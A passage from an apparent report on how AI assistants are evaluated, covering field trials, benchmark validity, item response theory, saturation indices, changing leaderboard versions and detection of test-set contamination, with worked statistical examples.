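Schools can also run short trials themselves. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports one in GCSE science, which British students study until about age 16. An AI tutor called Medly raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations compared with ordinary revision. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 31% did not take the second (33% of the control group and 28% of the tutored group). If the students who dropped out differed between the groups, the comparison is no longer fair.

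Small trials would be more useful if researchers could combine them. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a shared protocol, a standard form that researchers complete before an assistant goes into use. It would state who the users are, what the researchers will measure and when, the comparison, and which groups they will report separately. The results would go into a public database. Medicine already has reporting standards of this kind for clinical trials. Each trial would still test an ageing model, but a series of trials measuring the same outcome could show whether the benefits grow as models improve. The protocol would also make it harder for a company to choose its preferred measure after the trial.

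The quickest proposed method is to replace people with simulated users. A language model would play, for example, a junior developer under deadline pressure, and researchers would track how the developer's skills changed over simulated months of using an assistant. Mondal and Bhardwaj say this could take days of computing instead of months of fieldwork. They give no results from a working simulator, only a made-up example in which junior engineers' unaided skill falls by 23% at an invented company.

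They take seriously the objection that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the assistant it is testing, so they would first calibrate simulators against data from real users and would never rely on simulation alone to show that a system is useful. Simulators would therefore reduce the number of field trials but couldn't replace them. A good test would be to have a simulator predict the result of a trial that its makers hadn't seen. The Tennessee trial would have been hard to predict, because a model told to play a struggling student would probably ask the tutor for help, and most of the real students didn't.

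## Whether a score measures usefulness

Researchers can rank assistants using checkable answers, users' votes, graded work or field trials. If the rankings differ, someone has to decide which one measures usefulness. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. To assess it, researchers can check whether the test covers the tasks it is meant to represent, whether it measures only the intended quality, and whether its scores predict results outside the test.

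GSM8K is a popular set of school maths word problems. Annotators wrote the problems from varied examples, so the set covers a fair range of school arithmetic. But a system may get an answer wrong because it misread the problem. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, but find it less clear what the scores show about logical reasoning. The test also can't show whether an assistant with a high score can help a family plan its budget.

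### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and used GSM8K as a worked example. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them by keyword and with GPT-4o mini, and had 29 experts read the remaining papers. The experts recorded how each paper defined the quality it tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

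| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the quality it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of validity | 53.4% |
| Picks at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Uses margins of error or statistical tests to compare systems | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Some of these figures make the benchmarks look better than they are. Nearly half of the definitions were of qualities that researchers define in different ways, such as harmlessness, and a mere suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence of validity. But the figure for random sampling makes the benchmarks look worse than they are, because 55.2% of benchmarks at least partly used another reasonable method, which is to define a range of tasks and deliberately choose some from across it. Only 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easy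 to get. Relying on such data can cause problems even when the questions are good. For example, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a system's score on it may not predict how the system handles large ones.

All these percentages are approximate, because when two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.52. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review and everything after 2024, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

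Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the quality being tested.
2. Measure that quality and nothing else.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the test is valid.

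This is sensible advice, but a team could follow all of it without ever observing a user. The last recommendation is to argue that the test is relevant to real applications, which doesn't require measuring what happens in them.

In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues rated 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The criteria cover four stages of a benchmark's life, with 14 on design, 11 on implementation, 18 on documentation and three on maintenance. The team set no criteria for a fifth stage, retirement, because they couldn't assess it for benchmarks still in use. At least two team members reviewed each benchmark and gave it 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion.

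The benchmarks varied widely in quality. Most didn't report whether differences between systems were statistically significant, and most didn't make their results easy to replicate. Many of the criteria are about documentation and code, such as stating a licence or providing a quick-start guide, so a benchmark could meet those and still measure the wrong thing.

### Developers rarely report the same tests

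A valid test is little help in choosing between two assistants if only one has a published score. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most popular was AIME 2025, a maths competition, which appeared in 46.8% of announcements. Two announcements picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time (0.468²).

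Developers can also see their scores before they decide which tests to highlight. Suppose two equally good models take the same ten tests and each comes out ahead on five by chance. If each developer reports only the five that its model won, each will appear to have the better model. Private testing on Arena inflates ratings in a similar way.

Developers may also label the same test differently. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Tests described in broad terms may concentrate on a few subjects. Baack and colleagues classify GPQA Diamond as a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but 90% of its questions are about chemistry or physics. Mathematics makes up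 41% of Humanity's Last Exam.

The study covers only public announcements, and developers may publish other scores in their technical documents. An expert may therefore be able to make comparisons that a reader of the announcements can't.

### Separating difficulty from ability

If two systems have answered different questions, their percentages can mislead, because one set may be harder. Item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system together. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the simplest version:

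P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. Arena uses the same curve for battles between models, with a second model in place of the question. One unit of ability corresponds to about 174 Arena points.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) warns against using a question's failure rate as a measure of its difficulty, because the rate also depends on which systems answered the question. Suppose question A has a difficulty of 0 and question B has a difficulty of 2. System X, with an ability of 1, has a 73% chance of getting A right and a 27% chance of getting B right. For system Y, with an ability of 3, the chances are 95% and 73%. If X answered only A and Y answered only B, both questions would have an expected success rate of 73% and would look equally hard.

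Once both systems have answered both questions, researchers can separate difficulty from ability. The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), equals θ − *b*. For X, this value is 1 on question A and −1 on question B, and for Y it is 3 and 1. The questions differ by 2 for either system because the system's ability cancels out. Likewise, the systems differ by 2 on either question. Real results are mostly single right or wrong answers, so researchers use a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit many answers at once.

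Estimating a question's difficulty precisely requires answers from many different systems, but a benchmark often has far more questions than systems. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes this problem and defines "ability" only as performance in the benchmark's own subject under its own procedure. The method can make a comparison fairer, but a high ability estimate from a set of maths puzzles shows only that a system can solve such puzzles.

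### A competition to predict the answers

If a few properties of systems and questions explain most results, researchers should be able to predict whether a system will answer a question correctly without running the test. A Stanford laboratory has organised a competition to find out how well this works. Under the rules in AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, an entrant's program reads a description of an AI system and a question, then gives the probability that the system will answer correctly. The same model in two harnesses counts as two systems. The questions come from hidden benchmarks that entrants can't use to prepare.

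The program first predicts without any results from the hidden benchmark, then again after seeing 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the system's graded answers to other questions from that benchmark. The penalty for each prediction is its Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability that the answer is correct and *y* is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The penalty for a prediction of 80% is 0.04 if the system is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Always predicting 50% gives a penalty of 0.25. Half of the final score depends on predictions made with three or fewer known answers, because AIMS is meant to help hospitals, schools and businesses that can grade only a few.

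AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* set an entry deadline of 20 November 2026, and the results available so far come from trial runs. One entrant's paper, *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), reports that its program had an average Brier score of 0.199 (90% interval 0.166 to 0.227) before it was given any answers. The average covers 39 cases from seven hidden benchmarks, and the program scored better than a constant prediction of 50% in 33 of the cases.

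This is a real but modest gain, and it doesn't show that the program can predict which questions a system will get right. If a system answers 73% of a benchmark's questions correctly, a program that predicts 73% for every question will score about 0.197, slightly better than this one. A good estimate of the average is useful to a buyer, but it is easier to make than accurate predictions for individual questions.

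The competition also takes each benchmark's scoring as given. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026), by another entrant, notes that in some tasks a recorded success means an attack on the system worked. A perfect program would predict what a test records, whether or not that result relates to usefulness.

### Whether different tests measure different qualities

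Two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had problems with answer formats, they found that rankings on reasoning tests resembled rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they resembled rankings on other reasoning tests. They also used item response theory to estimate either one shared ability for each pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each benchmark. For reasoning and knowledge, the shared ability predicted individual answers almost as well as the separate ones.

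Sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or an AI judge, predicted similar rankings between tests about twice as strongly as claiming to measure the same quality. Two tests of open-ended work may therefore agree partly because both use AI judges.

A test can measure something other than what its name suggests, as with BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias test in recent commercial releases.

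Similar rankings don't prove that two tests measure the same thing, since a generally more capable model may do better on both. Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for general ability. They also left out tests that need human graders or more than one exchange, so their results don't cover users' votes or most finished work.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) included tests closer to paid work. Its data came from an independent leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, represented professional work or tool use. The rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.79. When Zhu held out one of the four work tests, the average of the other 11 benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in its scores.

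This supports the defenders of checkable tasks, since cheap tests seem to provide much of the same information as expensive ones. Exams alone would probably predict less than 77%, because the 11 benchmarks included the other three work tests. Newer models are also better at almost everything, and release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Models from the same season differ less, and a correlation across old and new models may not hold for a buyer choosing among them. Zhu also did not compare any of the scores with results outside the leaderboard.

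### From scores to results outside the test

The evidence on votes is limited. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares ratings on LMArena with scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and finds that models with higher puzzle scores don't always get higher ratings. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compares standard benchmarks with people's preferences, but only for four Llama 2 models. Two unrelated rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly, so anyone who checks many benchmarks will find some matches by luck.

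*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides better evidence on what happens when a person uses the model. It used 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU to compare a model answering alone, people answering alone, and people answering after a chat with the model. The main study had 650 participants, who earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

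The model's accuracy on a question correlated at only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people who used it. Random error can't explain this, because the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if the two accuracies had been the same. The correlation between the model's accuracy and how much people improved on their own answers was even lower, at about 0.26. When the models answered alone in their own words, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points. When people used the models, its lead fell to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. People sometimes left out part of the question, which lowered both models' accuracy, but they also caught some of the weaker model's mistakes.

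A more realistic test brought the models' scores closer to the users' results. When the models had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, their scores differed from the users' results by 21 points on average. When they could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points.

The link was weaker still in medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models named one in fewer than 34.5%, and a control group of people who mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge did better.

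In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, but many users didn't include it in their final answer. The models' scores on matching medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users' success rate was below 20%. Simulated patients didn't solve this problem, because they did better than the real participants and their results were only weakly related to the real ones.

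The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and the participants were acting out ten invented cases. A newer assistant might ask better questions. But *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that better benchmarks alone can't close the gap, because a benchmark can't be used to show that its own measure of success matches what happens to patients.

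An accidental test with current models began on 12 June 2026, when a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and measured the share of their proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. To allow for other events in those weeks, Hua subtracted the change in this share among 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5.

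Access to Fable 5 raised the share by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five other upgrades, the share fell by 0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2), although the newer models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on the benchmark. Developers who upgraded completed about 2.4% more changes a week than those who didn't, but the interval ran from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

These results are good evidence against a large jump in accepted work, but weak evidence that the better model was no more useful. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already got 92.7% of their changes accepted, so the share couldn't have risen by 10 points. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the programmers had accepted 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. Acceptance therefore shows that they were satisfied, but it doesn't show whether the code was good or how long the work took them.

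Hua suggests people mostly give AI tasks the older model could already do. That would fit METR's pilot, in which Fable 5 gave a large speed-up over Opus 4.6 on a single demanding task. Hua also cites an experiment on assigned office tasks in which each year of model progress cut working time by about 8%. A model with a higher score may help people with hard tasks but make no visible difference on easy ones.

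### Scoring the same assistants in four ways

None of these studies measured the same assistants in all four ways. Researchers could pick one kind of work, such as preparing for an exam, and about 30 assistants released close together. Each assistant would answer checkable questions, compete for users' votes and produce finished work for experts to grade without knowing which assistant made it. The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of the assistants or to none, and measure what those people achieved. If usefulness means helping people do what they want, researchers should judge the other three measures by how well they predict what people achieve.

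The number of assistants matters as much as the number of people. If exam scores and people's gains had a correlation of 0.6 across 12 assistants, the 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.87, or from almost no relation to a very strong one. With 30 assistants, it would run from 0.31 to 0.79. Finding 30 would be hard because two settings of one model are too alike to count as separate assistants.

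The number of people needed is manageable. In StudentBench, the trial of AI tutors, students' gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points. With that spread, 256 people per assistant would give each average gain a standard error of 1 point. Thirty assistants would require 7,680 people plus a control group, a little over three times as many as StudentBench had. If the assistants' true effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, this sampling error would lower the correlation by only about a tenth.

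If exam scores predicted people's gains as well as the more expensive votes and expert grades did, organisers would have little reason to pay for those. They would have a reason to collect votes alongside exam scores if votes improved the prediction after accounting for the scores. The result may depend on the type of work, because a student can copy a practice question into the chat, while a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment in a field where users must describe the problem themselves.

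## How long a shared test stays informative

A test that measures the right quality still doesn't help people choose an assistant if the best assistants all get nearly the same score. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, five leading models from 2025 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five questions. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this problem in 60 benchmarks and looked for features that help a test stay informative.

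### Saturation, stagnation and human-level scores

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may become informative again when a new kind of model arrives, such as one that can use tools, but scores on a saturated benchmark have little room left to rise.

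Whether a test still separates systems does not depend on how well people do on it. A test on which people score 92% could still separate a system that scores 93% from one that scores 99%, and a test can stop separating systems that are all much worse than people.

Wrong reference answers put a test's ceiling below 100%, and nobody knows exactly how far below. Akhtar and colleagues therefore use the best score so far as their estimate. But the best system is then always at the ceiling, so their measure can't distinguish a saturated test from one on which systems have stopped improving before reaching the ceiling. It gives a very high saturation value to LiveBench, a general test whose organisers regularly update the questions, although the leading models scored only about 79% on it.

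### The saturation index

The measure compares the gap between the first and fifth systems with the standard error of that gap. Let *s*₁ and *s*₅ be their scores and *n* the number of questions:

SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n* )

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

index = e^(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error and close to 0 when the gap is large. Suppose the first system scores 92% and the fifth 88% on 2,500 questions. The formula divides by the square root of the number of questions, here 50, so the standard error is √((0.0736 + 0.1056)/50), or about 6 points. Dividing the 4-point gap by this error gives an *R* of 0.67. The index is then about 0.64, which Akhtar and colleagues class as moderate saturation.

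The usual formula for the standard error has *n* where this one has √*n*. Akhtar and colleagues made the change because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want size to dominate the results. In the example, the usual formula with all 2,500 questions gives a standard error of 0.85 points. The gap between the two scores is nearly five times that, so the index is practically zero. The same two scores can therefore indicate a test that is losing its value or one that separates the systems easily, depending on which formula is used.

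The effect is just as large on real benchmarks. The last column below applies the usual formula to the figures that Akhtar and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with full *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
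| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

LiveBench and MATH-500 had stopped separating the top five, since the gap among them on each test was less than two ordinary standard errors. LiveCodeBench still separated them, although its published index counts as high saturation. On any test with more than about 116 questions, a gap that gives an index of exactly 0.7 is statistically significant by the usual formula.

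Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depend on this choice. When they used the full *n*, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. They also sort benchmarks into five bands, from very low to very high saturation, but only 18.3% stayed in the same band. Comparing the first system with the third instead of the fifth kept 48.3% in the same band. They stress that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring band, but MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each moved three bands. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by how crowded the top is, but poor for counting how many are saturated.

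### What the 60 benchmarks had in common

The researchers took most of the benchmarks from model developers' reports published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those that appeared in at least five. Of the final 60, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher, and 14 of those had 0.9 or higher. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on the √*n* formula, and the share would be smaller with the usual one.

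A benchmark's age and its number of questions predicted the index most consistently when the researchers considered all the features together. The effect of size is partly built into the formula. Scores of 92% and 88% give an index of 0.82 on 500 questions, 0.64 on 2,500 and 0.41 on 10,000, so a larger test gets a lower index even if systems do equally well. The built-in effect is useful to know about because larger tests do measure small differences better, but it isn't a finding about how benchmarks age.

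Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. The sample may understate the trend, because the researchers needed up-to-date leaderboards and so may have missed old tests that everyone had abandoned. For anyone planning a new benchmark, the figure for the newer group is more worrying, because it means many tests became saturated within two years.

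Tests written by experts had lower saturation than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, still distinguished between models after years of use. But the crowdsourced tests were older on average, and experts tend to write harder questions, so the study can't show that expertise itself made the difference. Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice had no detectable effect. Multilingual tests seemed to last longer, but they were 16 months younger on average.

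Akhtar and colleagues also found no benefit from keeping test data private, and they conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time, so even if all four private ones had been unsaturated, that would have been weak evidence that privacy helps. The researchers compared the index values themselves, which uses more of the data, but four values can't rule out a large benefit.

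Even if secrecy keeps a test's answers out of a model's training data, models can still get better at the task. GAIA keeps the answers to its official test secret, yet one system answered 93% of the questions correctly.

### Larger, harder and newer tests

Organisers can make a test last longer by adding questions, but the number they need rises quickly. By the usual formula, they would need about 6,000 questions to distinguish a system that scores 92% from one that scores 91% with 95% confidence, or fewer if they compared the systems question by question. Each GAIA question took two hours of annotators' time, and at that rate 6,000 questions would take 12,000 hours. A set that large is impractical when each task takes an expert weeks to prepare.

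Harder questions leave more room for scores to rise, but removing the easy ones adds no information. The second version of CritPt has 70 research-level physics problems. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would also have solved the other 30, their scores on the full set would have been 84% and 78%. The gap is nearly twice as wide on the hard subset, but in both cases it amounts to four or five problems. Dropping the easy problems saves money, but separating the models better would require new hard ones.

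Regular refreshes make it less likely that developers have trained on the questions, but they don't widen the gap between models that are equally good. LiveBench's top five models were within 1.1 points of one another despite the updates, probably because new questions of similar difficulty are about equally hard for all of them. Someone also has to write, check and pay for each new batch.

A new test can fail to separate the leading models even when the top score is low. Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode 2.0 to its index on the day the test came out. The test has 132 tasks in real software projects, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%, and the next three models all scored 42%. With only 132 tasks, the standard error of that 4-point difference could be as large as 6 points. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the top of the ranking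 was close to stagnated from the start, even though more than half the scale was unused.

### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests, shows how quickly a shared measure can change. According to its version history, the firm revised the index in January, June, August, September and October 2026. By the end of October, it had removed or changed all ten tests in the January version. The firm dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 in January, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September.

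Each major revision changed the scale. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below after the January revision. In July, Artificial Analysis had the top three at 60, 59 and 57 on a slightly revised version. In version 5, released on 27 October, the top three scored 58, 57 and 55. These were newer models, so the lower scores don't mean that AI got worse. The spread among the top three was still three points, but the new tests did separate the leaders from the rest. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50, compared with six companies in July.

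The comparison between open-weight and proprietary models changed even more. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available, the gap in version 5 was 26 points. The open models were furthest behind on two of the newly added tests. A chart joining the two versions would show a sudden decline that came largely from the change of tests.

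To avoid this, organisers can link the versions by running some of the same systems on both. Suppose a system scores 90% on the old version and 50% on the new one. The natural logarithm of its odds of answering correctly falls from 2.2 to 0, so under item response theory the new version is 2.2 units harder, assuming the questions within each version are equally difficult. A later system takes only the new version and scores 73%, which gives log-odds of 1.0. Its log-odds on the old version would be 3.2, or a score of about 96%. An improvement from 50% to 73% on the new version therefore corresponds to one from 90% to 96% on the old.

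One linking system isn't enough, because it may be unusually good at the new questions. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and false answers, models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version, but the median difference was only 0.6. Some models must have lost much more than others, so subtracting the same amount from every old score would be roughly right for most models and wrong for a few. Running old systems again costs money, and it becomes impossible once a company withdraws a model.

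Ratings from head-to-head comparisons need a fixed point too. On AA-Briefcase, its test of office projects, the firm sets GPT-5.5's rating at 1000 and rates other models relative to it. When the firm adds a model, it also freezes that model's rating for the index, so that models added later don't change old scores. The drawback is that the frozen rating stays the same even if later comparisons show it was too high or too low.

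Scores can shift even if every question stays the same. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade some of its tests and updated one test, which raised scores slightly. It later gave programs in a science coding test 300 seconds to run instead of 60, because correct but slow code had been failing. Both changes were improvements, but an unchanged model tested before and after them could appear to have got better. A score therefore needs a version number that covers the grader as well as the questions.

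Some organisations offer a separate measure to track progress over the years. Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index with a single continuous scale alongside version 5, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks for the same purpose. Separate measures make sense because someone choosing a model today needs current tests, while someone studying the pace of AI needs scores that are comparable from year to year.

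### ASI-Bench and the price of difficulty

Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that making good tests for the best models is now harder than raising the models' scores on them. For example, more than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours writing, reviewing and testing the tasks for ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *ASI-BENCH*). They started with over 1,300 ideas and spent more than 500 hours for each task in the final set.

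The design lets organisers make the same task harder. In one project, an agent must predict how a physical system will develop. At the first level, it gets the governing equation, the numerical method and the steps for solving it. At the second, it gets only guidance on which kind of equation and method to use. At the third, it gets just the data, the goal and a list of required outputs. The fourth adds irrelevant information. The scoring is the same at every level, so if agents master the first, the organisers can still compare them on the third without writing new tasks.

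Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the average score was 50.9 at the first level, 29.1 at the second, 26.6 at the third and 27.0 at the fourth. Removing the detailed steps made the tasks much harder, but removing the choice of method or adding distractions made little further difference, so in practice the four levels provide about two degrees of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues say the benchmark is "far from saturated", and cite the average score of 26.6. An average over 18 systems is weak evidence for this, because saturation concerns the best systems, whose scores support the claim better. At the third level, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.6 on its highest reasoning setting, and the fifth-placed system scored 31.7. By the usual formula, that gap is a little over two standard errors. By the formula with √*n*, the index would be about 0.5, or moderate saturation, despite that gap. The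 test has so few tasks that it can separate strong systems from weaker ones but not close rivals, such as the second- and third-placed systems, which were effectively tied at 40.9 and 40.7.

Those results are from August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A benchmark with low scores at launch also may not stay difficult for long. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Zhou and colleagues invite other researchers to contribute tasks so that their benchmark stays difficult. If they accept many, they will have to make scores comparable across versions or start a new ranking.

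Making a test harder can also make it a worse measure of usefulness. Few people ask an assistant to run a physics project from raw data. Hua's study of programmers suggested that people mostly give AI tasks that older models could already do. If so, a test that stays hard enough to separate the best models will increasingly measure help that most users don't need.

### When to retire a test

Akhtar and colleagues advise organisers to set rules for revising or retiring a benchmark when they design it. Without such rules, organisers have reasons to delay changes. Artificial Analysis said in September that it had held back changes to keep its index stable while companies released major models. It dropped GPQA Diamond that month as saturated. The 2025 scores that Akhtar and colleagues list for that test already give a saturation index of about 0.8.

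If the top five systems score within the ordinary margin of error of one another for two rounds of testing, the organisers could review the questions that all five still miss. If most of those questions are faulty, scores have reached their real ceiling and the organisers should drop the test from the ranking. If the questions are sound but hard, progress has only stalled, and the organisers should keep the test and add similar questions. Without this review, they may mistake faulty questions for hard ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions, so the test itself caused part of the plateau.

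Saturation is good news if the test is valid and the scores are near the real ceiling, because it means several assistants can do the task. A buyer who needs only that task can then choose by price. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27. It is reasonable to remove such a test from a ranking of the best models, but its result should stay public.

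When systems score close to 100%, their error rates matter more than their scores. A system that is right 99.8% of the time makes a quarter as many mistakes as one that is right 99.2% of the time, which could be important to a pharmacy that asks it thousands of questions a week. A 500-question test can't reliably distinguish the two. Doing so would take about 1,100 questions, and even one wrong reference answer in a hundred would hide the difference. Old tests can also show when a new model has lost an ability that earlier ones had. Artificial Analysis took IFBench, a test of following instructions, out of its index in June but still runs it on new models.

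## Whether tests should be public or secret

If a test is public, anyone can check its answers and reproduce its results. But developers can also train their models on it, deliberately or by accident, so a high score may mean only that a model has seen the questions. Organisers who keep a test secret reduce that risk, but everyone else has to trust their questions and scoring.

Outsiders found the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. But a model can also be trained on a public test and score well without being a useful assistant. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small models trained on public test sets. One of them scored 99.5 on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, while GPT-4o, the best model on the HELM leaderboard, scored 80.4.

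### How answers get into training data

If researchers post a test online, people may copy its questions into code repositories, forums and papers. A developer who later trains a model on web text may then include the questions and answers in the training data. Some organisers add a canary string, a unique series of characters that developers can search for to exclude files that contain it. This works only if the copies keep the string and developers filter for it.

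Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions without having trained on them, and a fifth of the questions leak into its training data. If it gets all the leaked ones right, it will score 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68%, or 8 points too high. A model that can answer only 30% would gain 14 points from the same leak. Leaks therefore tend to make weak models look closer to strong ones, and they can reverse the order if only the weaker model was trained on the questions.

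Keeping a test off the web doesn't prevent every leak. The answers may have been public before the test existed, as with tasks based on old bug fixes. A company that runs its model on its own servers also receives every question a tester sends, as Singh and colleagues noted about Arena. The company can promise not to train on those questions, but outsiders can't easily check.

### Ways of detecting contamination

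The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Usually only the developer can do this, and *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) proposes that developers publish the result. But *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that a search for matching strings of words can miss paraphrases and translations.

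Outsiders have to look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on the test questions. They can ask it to complete a question word for word, but a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it. They can also check the probabilities that the model gives to each word, which should be higher for text it was trained on. But simple text also gets high probabilities, and many companies don't reveal these figures.

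*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the order of a test's questions to detect whether a model trained on them. A model that has never seen the test should not assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, so a much higher probability for the published order is good evidence that the model trained on the file. The method worked on a model with only 1.4 billion parameters and a test of 1,000 questions, but it would miss contamination if the developer had shuffled the questions before training.

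Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a way to detect memorised text using only the model's output. They ask a model to predict words in a passage, first without and then with three related passages as context. The related passages usually help the model predict new text but interfere when it has memorised the text. In one example, the related passages corrected ten predictions and spoiled one in a patent the model had not seen. In a patent from its training data, they corrected two and spoiled 11.

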